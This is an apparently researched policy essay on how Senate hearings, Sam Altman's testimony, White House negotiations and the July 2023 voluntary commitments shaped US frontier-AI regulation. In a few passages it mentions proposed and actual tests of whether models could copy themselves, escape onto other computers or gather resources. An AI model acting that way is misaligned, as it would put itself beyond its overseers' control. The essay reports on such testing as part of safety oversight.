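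Richard Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, reminded the hearing that a week earlier the committee had unanimously approved four bills on the abuse of children on social media, an issue that had gone almost two decades without attention. According to Boak and O'Brien, Biden also believed the government had been late to address the risks of social media, and he linked the delay to mental health problems among young people.

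This motive helps to explain why officials wanted to act before AI had caused a disaster on the scale they feared. It also shaped what they wanted. Before any witness spoke, Blumenthal proposed that AI companies test their systems, disclose known risks, give independent researchers access, and be liable for harm. Transparency and legal accountability later became headings in his framework with Hawley. Witnesses usually submit written statements before a hearing, so Blumenthal may already have read Altman's, but these demands were familiar from the debate about social media. He didn't mention licensing in his opening statement, and regret over social media does not obviously lead to it.

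Regret about social media can't explain the timing by itself, because senators had been unhappy about it for years. Hawley gave another reason when he told the hearing that "a year ago, we couldn't have had this hearing", because the technology had not yet burst into public consciousness. His remark is good evidence that public attention mattered, because he was the subcommittee's senior Republican and helped lead its work on AI, yet he credited the technology's sudden fame rather than himself, Altman or the advocates. He may have exaggerated slightly, since Congress had been holding hearings on AI for years, but those hearings had drawn far less interest.

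### China and Europe

Competition with China gave both parties another reason to pay attention. Hawley mentioned in his opening statement that China and other adversaries were developing the same technology. On 11 April, two days before Schumer's announcement, China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound. Stanford HAI records that China's rules on deepfakes had already taken effect in January and that the final generative AI rules followed in August.

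Rivalry with China could be a reason for or against regulation, though. It favoured tighter control over chips and model weights, which a foreign government might steal, and it suited an order based on the Defense Production Act. Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. But anyone who feared losing a race with China had a reason to oppose licensing or a pause, because both might slow American companies. The rivalry therefore fits the order's reporting duties better than it fits the public proposals from Altman and the Future of Life Institute.

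European legislators were further ahead than Washington. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and negotiators reached a deal on it in December 2023, six weeks after Biden's order. The original draft sorted AI systems mainly by their use, with the strictest rules for uses such as hiring or policing, and had no specific rules for frontier models. The European Parliament added duties for developers of large general-purpose models to its version in June 2023. Europe could have given American officials the idea of regulating models as well as uses, but the Parliament adopted its position during the surge of attention to ChatGPT, so it and the American officials may both have been reacting to that.

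Foreign events probably affected the date of the order. Biden signed it two days before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit, which Harris attended. Boak and O'Brien wrote that the order gave the United States its own position while other countries were hurrying to write theirs. The summit was a natural deadline for work already months old, but it cannot explain why the White House started that work.

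### Biden's own concern

Biden's aides also pointed to his own reaction to AI. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, and had heard how software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Boak and O'Brien reported that this led him to give priority to labelling and watermarking AI-generated material, and that he worried about scammers phoning older people in the voice of someone they loved. Blumenthal had demonstrated the same danger at the May hearing by playing a recording of a clone of his own voice reading a speech that ChatGPT had written.

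Reed also said that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, a Tom Cruise film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Hagy and Jones (2023) wrote in *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order* that the film had helped to inspire the order, but their own dates suggest that it did not play a large role. By 20 June the press was already reporting that Biden's staff were preparing executive orders on AI. The film came out on 12 July, and the seven companies made their commitments nine days later. Biden watched it at Camp David on an unknown date. Reed said only that Biden would have found plenty more to worry about in the film "if he hadn't already been concerned". The film could have strengthened Biden's interest while his staff were finishing the order, but it almost certainly did not start the work.

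Reed did not give dates for the fake images or the voice cloning, so it is harder to say whether they came early enough. The first well-documented sign of Biden's interest in 2023 is a meeting with his council of science advisers on 4 April, where he discussed the risks of AI and said companies had to make sure their products were safe. The meeting took place less than two weeks after the date of the pause letter and a month before the chief executives came to the White House. Boak and O'Brien add that his science advisers focused on AI at two meetings and his cabinet discussed it at two more. Four days before he signed the order, a meeting to review it was scheduled for 30 minutes but lasted 70, even though he was dealing with a mass shooting in Maine and the war between Israel and Hamas.

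These accounts call for some caution because they come from aides who had reason to portray their boss as curious and decisive. They explain the order's content more convincingly than its timing. Biden's concern about fake images and voices fits the order's provisions on labelling AI-generated material. However, cloning a voice does not require a frontier model, and it is no reason to ask developers how they protect their model weights.

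### Why single out frontier models?

ChatGPT and GPT-4 explain the growth in attention better than anything the executives or advocates did in public. They came first, and legislators' interest rose in many countries at once. They also largely explain why officials acted in 2023 rather than some years later, especially once regret over social media had made waiting look irresponsible. The pause letter may have brought some of this forward by weeks or even months, but it came so soon after GPT-4 that the timing cannot show whether it did.

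Conditions that neither group controlled also did much to shape the legal form of federal action. According to the two Stanford HAI reports, Congress passed nine AI-related bills in 2022 and only one in 2023, even though legislators discussed AI far more in 2023. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* identifies the lack of consensus in Congress as the biggest obstacle to comprehensive legislation. Biden's chief of staff recalled him saying that he wanted to move faster than "a normal government pace", and to do so he had to rely on promises from companies and on powers he already had. He did not have to use the Defense Production Act against AI developers, though, and could have stopped at voluntary guidance, as the White House had with the Blueprint.

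Earlier federal work and public worries can account for the provisions on testing in general, watermarking, privacy, and protection against discrimination, but they do much less to explain why the White House treated a small class of the most capable models as a separate problem. The Blueprint, the NIST framework and the first draft of the European AI Act all dealt mainly with how people use AI, and most of the dangers that troubled Biden and Blumenthal came from products already on sale. By contrast, the July commitments and the order's reporting duties mainly covered models more powerful than any then available.

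ChatGPT may have encouraged the focus on frontier AI a little, because a few companies had built the best-known models and officials could meet their leaders together. The export controls had also led the Commerce Department to think about AI in terms of computing power. But neither gave officials a reason to ask whether a future model might help someone make a biological weapon or copy itself to another computer. Those ideas had to come from people already thinking about models that did not yet exist, who in 2023 worked mostly at the leading AI companies and at organisations trying to restrain those companies.

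## What did Altman's Senate testimony change?

On 16 May 2023, Altman asked senators to consider regulating models more capable than any then on sale. His testimony is the most visible evidence that company executives influenced federal policy. This evidence is unusually easy to check because the official transcript records what senators said before and after he made his case, and the subcommittee's two leaders published their own plan within four months.

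### How Altman came to testify

Blumenthal told Altman that he had been "very constructive in calling attention to the pitfalls" of AI and that this was why the senators wanted him at the hearing, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript. Nobody said whether OpenAI had first offered him as a witness. Blumenthal and Hawley had already agreed to hold more hearings, and other industry leaders had promised to come, so another chief executive could probably have taken Altman's place if he had refused.

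Thirteen senators attended the hearing, four of them from outside the subcommittee. Congress is usually hostile to technology executives, but Axios reported that senators welcomed Altman as an entrepreneur keeping the country competitive. Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

Altman also made his case in private. He had dinner with about 60 members of Congress the night before the hearing and took questions for more than two hours, according to Axios, and he was due to brief House members later on the day of the hearing. Blumenthal thanked the OpenAI and IBM witnesses for meeting senators privately and "helping to guide what we're going to do". Booker also mentioned earlier conversations with Altman.

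These meetings make it harder to isolate the effect of the testimony. If Altman hadn't testified, he might have stayed away from Washington altogether, or he might have skipped only the hearing and still attended the dinner. But even if he had already urged Blumenthal in private to support licensing, the senator had not yet taken up the idea when he gave his opening statement.

### What Altman proposed

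Altman's request grew firmer during the hearing. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain level of capability. Registration is the milder of the two because it does not require permission. In the statement, he also wanted a broad range of experts to write and update the safety standards and asked policymakers to consider how licensing could work across borders, but he did not ask for a new American agency.

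In his opening remarks he mentioned licensing and testing but left out registration. Later Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three rules they would make if they were in charge for a day. Altman gave three:

- A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could take the licence away.
- Models would have to pass safety tests for dangerous capabilities before release. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers.
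- Independent experts, from neither the company nor the agency, would audit models against the standards.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models the law should regulate. Altman replied that the easiest measure was the amount of computing used to make a model, with a threshold that regulators could raise or lower. He would have preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Smaller companies, open-source developers and independent researchers would mostly stay below the threshold.

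Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that any licensing scheme could cover such a vast technology. Altman conceded that existing models did not need licensing, but he wanted it for models approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

The other two witnesses would have drawn the line elsewhere:

| Witness | What would trigger the strictest rules | Who would enforce them |
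|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | A model's capabilities, or the computing used to make it | A new licensing agency, with outside auditors |
| Marcus, New York University | Release to a very large number of people, such as 100 million | A new agency that could review products before release and recall them later |
| Montgomery, IBM | Use in a high-risk setting, such as an election | Mainly existing regulators |

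IBM's Montgomery urged Congress to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Asked whether there should be an agency for the technology, she said, "I don't think so", and she thought that only some tools might need a licence. She later agreed with Booker that she could imagine the need for a specialised agency, but explained that Congress should make sure it had the skills and resources to regulate how people used AI. The industry did not have a single position, so a senator who favoured licensing after the hearing was siding with OpenAI against IBM.

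Marcus wanted companies to show, before a wide release, that a product's benefits outweighed its harms, as drug makers must do for the Food and Drug Administration. He also supported an international agency and more public money for research on trustworthy AI. Because of Marcus, senators would have heard a case for approval before release even if Altman had not testified, which makes Altman's influence harder to isolate. But only Altman's proposal singled out frontier models. Marcus's rule depended on how widely a product was released, so it would cover a weak chatbot with 100 million users but might not cover a very powerful model that a company kept to itself.

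### Who raised a regulator first?

Altman deserves more credit for the idea of licensing than for the idea of a new agency. He was the first at the hearing to suggest licensing. But before he had said anything about an American agency, Durbin asked which existing agency could deal with AI, and Marcus answered that the country probably needed a new Cabinet-level organisation.

Senator Lindsey Graham then compared AI with nuclear power, where a federal commission licenses each plant. He asked Altman whether an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress" should oversee his tools, and Altman said OpenAI would be enthusiastic. Graham also suggested that the agency should be able to revoke licences, and Altman agreed. Altman included both the agency and that power when Kennedy asked for his proposals soon afterwards. He may already have favoured them, but Graham proposed them in public before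 he did. The senators may therefore have influenced some of what Altman proposed at the hearing.

Senator Peter Welch already wanted a regulator before the hearing. As a member of the House the previous year, he had introduced a bill to create a digital commission, and he planned to reintroduce it. He told the witnesses that Congress could never keep up with technology and "absolutely" had to have an agency. Senators also had written advice from outside OpenAI, since Blumenthal put ten submissions into the record, including a memorandum from the Future of Life Institute.

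Other senators were more doubtful. Hirono treated licensing as the witnesses' idea, telling them that "two of you said that we should have a licensing scheme", although she agreed that AGI might need one. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, warned that company scientists would easily outmaneuver an agency without money and expertise. Hawley thought regulators usually came under the control of the industries they were supposed to watch. He preferred to let people harmed by AI sue the companies.

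### Licensing before and after the hearing

Legal scholars had already proposed similar schemes. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), Matthew Scherer suggested an agency that would certify AI systems as safe, with stricter liability for anyone who sold an uncertified one. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt argued for a federal agency that could stop companies from releasing certain dangerous algorithms without its approval. Altman added the support of a chief executive whose company would be among the first to need a licence.

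The clearest change after the testimony came from Senator Hawley. On 7 June, 22 days after he had doubted that an agency would work, he announced five principles for AI legislation in his office's *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation* (2023). Fox News quoted the fifth, which would require companies working on generative AI models to obtain a licence.

Something probably changed Hawley's mind in those three weeks, most likely the hearing, but it is less clear that Altman persuaded him. Hawley said the licences were meant to protect consumers and promote transparency, concerns that Marcus and Blumenthal had pressed harder than Altman. He also wrote the principle to cover generative AI in general. If he had adopted Altman's argument, he would more likely have limited licensing to models above a threshold.

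That June, the executive director of CSET also told the House Science Committee that the country might need a new organisation to license AI software.

In July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung of GovAI and more than 20 co-authors, followed with the most detailed case for licensing frontier models. They proposed that governments set safety standards for these models, require developers to register and report information, and enforce the standards, possibly through licensing. Several authors worked at OpenAI, and others at Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but many came from universities, think tanks and non-profit research groups.

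The paper came out seven weeks after the hearing, so it cannot have been Altman's source. But a paper with so many authors usually takes months to write, and some of them were OpenAI employees. Altman may well have been presenting an idea that his policy staff had been developing with outside researchers. If so, his testimony helped bring the idea to Congress, but a wider group deserves credit for developing it.

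Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework in September. Three of its provisions can be compared with what people had said in May:

- **Licensing by an independent body.** Altman, Marcus and Graham had all supported licences and a new agency, and Welch had supported an agency.
- **Coverage.** The duty to register applied to sophisticated models, which resembles Altman's threshold, and to models for high-risk situations, which resembles Montgomery's focus on risky uses.
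- **The right to sue.** The summary by Akin also includes private rights of action, which let people take companies to court themselves. Hawley had proposed this at the hearing, and Marcus had warned that litigation would be too slow.

The senators seem to have combined proposals from several people with some of their own. *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (2023), published by his office, is consistent with this. It presented the framework as following several hearings with leaders from industry and universities, and named OpenAI among them. This acknowledges Altman's participation without crediting him for licensing.

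By then the proposal was Blumenthal and Hawley's. On 12 September Blumenthal called it "a blueprint for a path forward" (Senator Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*). Microsoft's president, Smith (2023), responded to it in his testimony that day, hoping it would make more room for the benefits of AI, especially in government services. *Licensing For A Better Future* (2023), by the advocacy groups Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, also referred to the senators' proposal and backed a similar tiered federal licensing regime, but none of this support produced a law.

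### What the hearings reveal about industry influence

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, by Rachel Leach, argues more broadly that technology companies influenced how senators thought about AI, whatever specific rules the companies asked for. Leach studied six hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony in total. She coded passages of one to six lines to identify the shared understandings of AI that came up.

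Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", but how accurate that is depends on who counts as industry. Her appendix places eight of the 21 witnesses (38%) in the technology industry alone. Adding the three it places in both industry and research, including Marcus, and two who had previously worked in the industry brings the total to 13 (62%). The other eight were four academics, three representatives of the news media and one state official.

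She found three ideas that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up. The first two were that AI would bring enormous benefits and that its development was inevitable. She calls the third "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's values and interests, so heavy regulation would help its rivals.

Her best evidence concerns AI's benefits. In May Altman said that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer or address climate change, but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, in July, Blumenthal listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's caveat. But Blumenthal had mentioned curing cancer in his May opening statement, before Altman spoke, so he did not necessarily get that idea from the hearings.

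To illustrate inevitability, she also quotes William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip maker NVIDIA, saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Booker saying that nobody could put it back. But Booker spoke in May and Dally in September, so Booker could not have been repeating Dally's remark. He may have picked up the idea from someone else in the industry, or simply used a common expression.

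The study is a thematic analysis, so it cannot measure how much a witness changed a senator's mind. That would require knowing what the senators thought beforehand, or comparing these hearings with similar ones that had fewer industry witnesses. Leach also illustrates her themes with representative quotations but does not report how often each theme appeared, so a reader cannot tell whether senators used an idea more after an executive expressed it.

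Leach's argument fits the pause letter better than licensing. Hawley asked the witnesses about the letter, and Altman said that audits and safety standards mattered more than a "calendar-clock pause". Blumenthal worried that foreign adversaries would continue developing AI during a pause. Booker said that nobody was going to pause, and even Marcus, who had signed the letter, agreed. But Leach also claims that neither Altman nor Blumenthal was willing to consider regulation that would slow AI development or limit the companies' power. That claim is hard to reconcile with Altman's support at the hearing for an agency that could take away his company's licence, or with Blumenthal's framework.

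### Was the request sincere?

Altman asked for licensing, but a critic could doubt that he wanted it. In June 2023 Billy Perrigo of TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the European AI Act while Altman was touring the world calling for regulation. Using European Commission documents, Perrigo described a September 2022 paper in which OpenAI argued to European officials that GPT-3, an earlier model, was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. A high-risk label would have brought strict duties on transparency and human oversight. The European Parliament later adopted a text that omitted the broad label OpenAI had opposed and gave developers of general-purpose models a shorter list of duties.

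OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for its views. It said it had described how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and had commented on the draft based on that experience. It added that the Act had changed considerably since then, and that OpenAI still supported the European Union's goal of making AI safe.

The two positions are compatible. In Brussels OpenAI opposed heavy duties on a model it was already selling, and in Washington Altman proposed licences for more powerful models that did not yet exist. Someone who thought GPT-3 fairly harmless and AGI dangerous would take both positions, but so would someone who wanted to look responsible without taking on a burden, because a licence for future models would have little effect on OpenAI in 2023. Both Marcus and Hawley also warned that regulation might end up serving the largest companies.

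Altman made some statements against OpenAI's interests. He told Welch that the regulatory pressure "should be on us" and on Google, not on start-ups. Marcus, one of OpenAI's sharpest critics, said that Altman's sincerity about his fears was obvious to someone sitting beside him. That is some evidence that the fears were real, but Altman could have sincerely feared AGI and still preferred rules that suited his company. His commitment to licensing proved weaker than it sounded, since in 2025 he told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be a mistake.

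Altman's influence, however, depended less on his motives than on what senators believed. Blumenthal said that many industries claim to support rules and then object to every specific one, but that he sensed a "genuine and authentic" willingness this time. An insincere request could have moved him just as much. The European episode is more useful for predicting what OpenAI would do once a binding law was close, but Congress never got close enough to passing one in 2023 to test that.

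### Attention, timing, content and legal form

Altman's testimony probably did little to increase senators' attention to AI, because they were interested before they invited him, but it may have changed what they paid attention to. During the hearing, Blumenthal quoted an old remark by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Marcus pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never told them what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

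By the end of the hearing, Blumenthal was saying the dangers of more capable AI might be closer than many people realised. He introduced the remark by mentioning his private talks with Altman, the closest he came to crediting Altman with an idea. At a later hearing, as Leach notes, Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but by then the extinction statement and other witnesses could also have influenced him.

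There is little sign that the testimony made the government act sooner. By then, the White House had met the chief executives, Schumer was working on legislation, and Blumenthal and Hawley had planned a series of hearings. Hawley released his principles soon afterward, but they imposed no duties on anyone.

The case for Altman's influence is strongest on the content of the Senate's plans. Without him, the framework might not have put licensing first, though it would probably still have included testing, transparency, liability and some kind of regulator, because Blumenthal, Hawley, Marcus and Welch wanted those things for their own reasons. Altman made licensing easier to support by weakening the usual objection that it would stifle an industry. Durbin noted that many senators had built their careers on keeping government out of business, and it must have been easier for them to consider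 licensing when the most famous company in the field was asking for it.

Altman's influence on the executive order is harder to establish. Biden's order used a computing threshold that officials could adjust, as Altman had suggested to Ossoff, and it covered tests for dangerous capabilities. But Altman gave no number for the threshold, and the Commerce Department was already using computing capacity in its export controls. OpenAI could also speak to the White House directly, so any influence it had on the order may not have come through the Senate.

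Altman did not get the legal form he asked for, a general licensing system with a new agency, which would have needed an act of Congress. The order's reporting duties were closer to the "registration" in his written statement, a milder option that he left out of his spoken testimony. Blumenthal had told the hearing that the industry did not have to wait for Congress, and he hoped that companies would act voluntarily. Seven companies made voluntary promises in July, but they made them to the White House.

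## Who shaped the July 2023 voluntary commitments?

The voluntary commitments began in May 2023, when Biden's staff asked the leading AI companies for ideas. The staff then wrote the text with the companies and announced it on 21 July. Each company was free to refuse, so the text could include only promises the companies would accept. The available accounts are fairly clear about who started the process but much less clear about who proposed each promise.

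### From the May meeting to the July announcement

On 4 May officials told the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft to come back in a month with ideas for rules for their industry, according to *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led the work. Reed's office and the companies then put together a document "laying out what the firms might agree to".

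Ben Buchanan, who became Biden's special adviser on AI that June, described the start slightly differently in an interview with the podcast Washington AI Network (2024). He said that Biden and Harris brought in the executives "to talk about the need for voluntary commitments", that officials then worked with the companies, and that the companies came back in July with meaningful promises. In his version, the White House had decided before the meeting that the commitments would be voluntary, whereas in the profile officials asked a more open question about rules. Buchanan was speaking 13 months later and knew how the process had ended, so he may have made it sound tidier than it was. The White House readout from the day records only that the executives promised to "continue engaging with the Administration". Still, in both Buchanan's account and the profile, the White House made the first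 move.

Officials also had a small voluntary promise to build on. By the day of the meeting, leading developers had agreed to a public evaluation of their models at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas that August, according to PBS's *White House holds news briefing as Biden plans to meet with Congress*. Smithsonian Magazine's *White House Urges A.I. Leaders to Consider the Technology’s Risks* explained that thousands of participants would check the models against guidelines the government had published the year before. Outside testing was therefore under discussion before the companies submitted their ideas.

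The readout lists three main topics for the 4 May discussion: openness about AI systems, ways to evaluate their safety, and protection from malicious actors. All three became commitments in July, in the form of public reports, red-team tests and security for model weights. The White House had apparently chosen much of the agenda in advance. The companies may have advised it privately first, but the topics also follow from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the NIST framework, which officials told the executives to respect.

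*Biden is calling in all the AI bigwigs* (Boak, 2023) reported on 20 June that the White House was seeking commitments from private companies to address the possible risks of AI. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, was overseeing the work, and senior officials were meeting two or three times a week. On 19 June, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had hosted a fundraiser for Biden's re-election campaign. The fundraiser shows that Microsoft had access to the president, but not that Scott talked to him about the commitments.

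According to the profile, administration officials later defended the commitments as what was possible in a month. Eleven weeks passed between the meeting and the announcement, so the officials may have been counting only the time spent on drafting. O'Brien and Miller reported that the White House also consulted several other countries about the text.

The companies left fewer accounts of the process. On 21 July Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that his company was making some promises beyond the common text, including support for licensing highly capable models. At least one company was therefore willing to endorse more than the text all seven signed, though supporting licensing committed Microsoft to little unless Congress passed a law.

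In an August 2023 interview published in Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks*, Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, was asked which commitments had been harder to get. She named none, but said that market realities limited how far individual companies could go. Her answer is consistent both with officials having dropped some of their demands during negotiations and with their having asked only for things the companies could easily give.

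These accounts show that officials asked the companies for ideas and then wrote the document with them, which rules out a simple government demand. The accounts also make it unlikely that the companies alone led the process. The best evidence that they did would be a company memo from before 4 May proposing a similar list of promises.

### What did Obama contribute?

Former President Barack Obama also met privately with technology companies at Biden's request and advised the White House for about five months, according to NBC News' *Biden quietly tapped Obama to help shape his AI strategy*. Aides to both presidents said the two men discussed AI by phone in June, and credited Obama with laying the groundwork for companies to accept tests of their models before release.

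Obama cannot have introduced the idea of testing, because the White House had discussed evaluation with the chief executives on 4 May and Altman had proposed safety tests to the Senate on 16 May, both before the call. He could still have made it easier for executives to agree. He was popular in Silicon Valley, and his administration had published a report on AI in 2016.

Obama may also have broadened what the companies agreed to test. The aides told NBC News that he urged industry leaders to think beyond national security, about bias, discrimination and the reliability of information. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) cites an Obama aide who said much the same. The final text includes bias and discrimination among the subjects for red-team tests. But civil rights groups had been raising both for years, and both were central to the Blueprint,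 so the text would probably have included them without him.

Both stories appeared in the week Biden signed the executive order, when aides to both presidents had reason to be generous with credit. The Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months* also gives Obama a key role in the testing agreement, but it drew on information from his office, so it adds little independent support. A statement from an executive that Obama had changed his company's position would be much stronger evidence.

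### The eight commitments

The table compares each promise with what came before it. For safety advocates, it uses the March 2023 pause letter, their best-known set of requests from before the negotiations. For the government, it relies mainly on the Blueprint and the NIST framework.

| Commitment | Did companies already do it? | Had safety advocates asked for it? | Was it in earlier federal documents? | What was left vague? |
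|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test models with internal and outside teams, including for weapons, cyber and self-copying risks | Some did. OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 | Yes. The letter called for safety protocols that outside experts would audit | Testing in general, but not for these frontier risks | Who the outside testers would be, and whether bad results would stop a release |
| 2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments | To some extent, through industry groups | Partly. The letter called for shared safety protocols | Yes, as general good practice | What to share, with whom and how soon |
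| 3. Protect unreleased model weights | Probably, since the weights were valuable | Partly. The letter mentioned tracking leaked models | Partly. NIST listed theft of models as a security concern | How strong the protection had to be |
| 4. Reward outsiders who report flaws | Some did. OpenAI had started a bug bounty in April | Not in the letter | Agencies had run similar schemes for ordinary software | The size of rewards, and legal protection for researchers |
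| 5. Help users recognise AI-generated images and sound | Some did. OpenAI put a visible mark on DALL-E 2 images | Yes. The letter called for watermarking | Only indirectly, as notice that people were dealing with an automated system | The deadline, and how hard a mark should be to remove |
| 6. Publish reports on models' abilities, limits and risks | Some did. OpenAI had published one for GPT-4 | Only in general terms, as more transparent systems | Yes | Which releases were "significant", and how much to disclose |
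| 7. Research bias, privacy and other risks to society | Yes, to varying degrees | Yes, for safety research | Yes | How much money or staff to provide |
| 8. Use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change | Yes | Not in the letter | Yes. The government was already funding AI research institutes | How much a company had to contribute |

None of the eight commitments was wholly new to the industry, so the companies could accept the text without changing their businesses much, although few were already doing all eight. The promises could still have had an effect, because a company can more easily drop a practice it adopted on its own than one it promised, along with six other companies, beside the president.

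The promises also differ in how specific they are to frontier AI. The last two could have come from almost any government statement about technology. The definition of covered models, the tests for severe risks and the protection of weights are more distinctive, so they offer the best chance of tracing where the text came from.

### The parts specific to frontier AI

#### Which models were covered

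The White House text covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier" but gave no measure of power, such as a test score or an amount of computing. "Current" could also mean either July 2023 or the date of each new release. The first reading would soon have covered almost every leading model, while under the second, a company that always stayed slightly behind its rivals might never have had a covered model.

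Limiting the commitments to models more powerful than those already released suited the companies because it exempted every product they were selling. It also matched Altman's argument in the Senate that existing models did not need licensing but much more capable ones would. But the pause letter had proposed nearly the same threshold when it called for a halt in training systems "more powerful than GPT-4". Officials might have adopted the limit from the companies or the safety advocates, or chosen it because companies would more readily accept restrictions on models they had not yet released.

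#### Tests for biological, cyber and self-copying risks

Under the first commitment, companies would test whether a model made it easier to develop or use biological, chemical or radiological weapons. They would also test whether it could control physical systems, copy itself, or help find and exploit software flaws, and they would test it for bias and discrimination.

OpenAI had already done much of this. Before it released GPT-4 in March, outside experts examined the model for cyber, biological and other risks. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, tested whether an early version could copy itself and gather resources. The self-copying test that Altman proposed to senators in May was therefore something OpenAI had recently tried with outside help.

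Earlier federal work does not explain where the self-copying test came from, so a company probably brought it into the negotiations, and OpenAI is the obvious candidate. But safety researchers outside the company had done the testing, so an executive may have taken their idea to the White House.

The text on biological and cyber risks could have come from more sources. On the day of the announcement, Zients told Axios (*Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority*, 2023) that one of the two big danger zones was national security, including biosecurity and cyberattacks. The other covered consumer scams, privacy and discrimination. The profile of Reed describes a cabinet meeting that summer where someone asked ChatGPT to make a bioweapon, which it could not do. Members of the cabinet evidently took the risk seriously enough to try, but the profile does not date the meeting, so it may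 have come too late to influence the text.

Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the companies did not say in the commitment how test results would affect their decisions to release a model. A company could find that its model helped people make weapons, report that it had tested the model, and release it anyway without clearly breaking the commitment.

#### Protection of model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without paying the developer and can often remove its safeguards. The companies promised to restrict the weights to staff who needed them for their jobs, store them in a secure environment, and set up a programme to detect insider threats.

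The government had its own reasons to want companies to protect their models from theft. Ee and O'Brien note that Paul Nakasone, who led the National Security Agency, and Nathaniel Fick, the ambassador for cyberspace, had warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models. Anne Neuberger, a White House adviser, said the government had already briefed AI companies on cybersecurity. Safety advocates worried about leaks too, since a developer cannot recall a model once copies have spread.

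The companies' own interest was probably enough, though. The text describes the model weights as "core intellectual property for their business" and compares the protection they need to that of other trade secrets. This wording let a company accept the promise as sound business practice without agreeing that its models were dangerous.

The promise covers only weights that a company has not released. Meta had released the weights of its Llama 2 models three days before the announcement and could continue to release models this way. Most of the other companies were more reluctant to do so, sometimes because they feared misuse. Despite these differences, the seven companies agreed to protect unreleased weights from theft, but they apparently could not agree on when a developer should release them.

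### Why similar wording does not identify the author

The watermarking commitment shows why similar wording is weak evidence of influence. The pause letter had called for watermarking, some companies were already marking images, and fake pictures had alarmed Biden in April. Zients told Axios that the White House wanted watermarking in place and asked how fast that could happen. The proposal could have come from any of them, and probably came from several.

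The inclusion of watermarking in the text is only weak evidence that safety advocates supplied the idea. Suppose there was an 80% chance that it would be included if they had supplied the idea, and a 70% chance if they had not. These figures are guesses, but they should be close together because so many other people wanted watermarking. By Bayes' rule, someone who started at even odds would end up only 53% sure that the advocates had supplied the idea (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 0.53).

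The exceptions in the commitments can be better evidence of who shaped them than the promises are. Companies did not have to mark sound that people could easily recognise as artificial, "such as the default voices of AI assistants". Amazon and Google sold voice assistants and had an obvious reason to ask for this exception, while safety advocates had almost none. If the chance of such a clause was 20% when companies edited the draft and 2% when officials wrote it alone, someone starting at even odds would end up about 91% sure that the companies had edited it.

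The exception does not prove that companies helped write the document, because an official with experience of the industry could have thought of it independently. But the passage on cyber risks contains a similar qualification, noting that a model's hacking abilities might also be useful for defence and therefore appropriate to include. Both clauses fit the account that companies and officials wrote the document together, and that the companies protected products they already sold or planned to sell.

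Buchanan's account of the public reports shows how hard it can be to credit even a well-known idea to either companies or their critics. He credited civil society with the "big idea" of model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and how well it performs. Most of the researchers who proposed model cards in a widely cited 2019 paper worked at Google, but several were also prominent critics of how companies used AI.

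### The Frontier Model Forum and the later signatories

In the second commitment, companies agreed to establish or join a forum to develop shared safety standards. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safe development of frontier models. They almost certainly began planning it before the announcement. Either they were already planning the forum and helped write a commitment that it would meet, or they began planning it because they knew the commitment was coming.

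Amazon, Meta and Inflection did not join the Frontier Model Forum at first, though Amazon and Meta did in May 2024. The White House may have made it easier for all the companies to cooperate. Researchers had worried that competition law might stop rivals from sharing safety information, and Ee and O'Brien thought the government's endorsement could help allay that concern. The companies may therefore have gained more than good publicity from the agreement.

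In September, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Zients brought a second group of companies to the White House, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI accepted the text that the first seven had negotiated, with the important change that each company's promises now covered models more powerful than its own best existing model.

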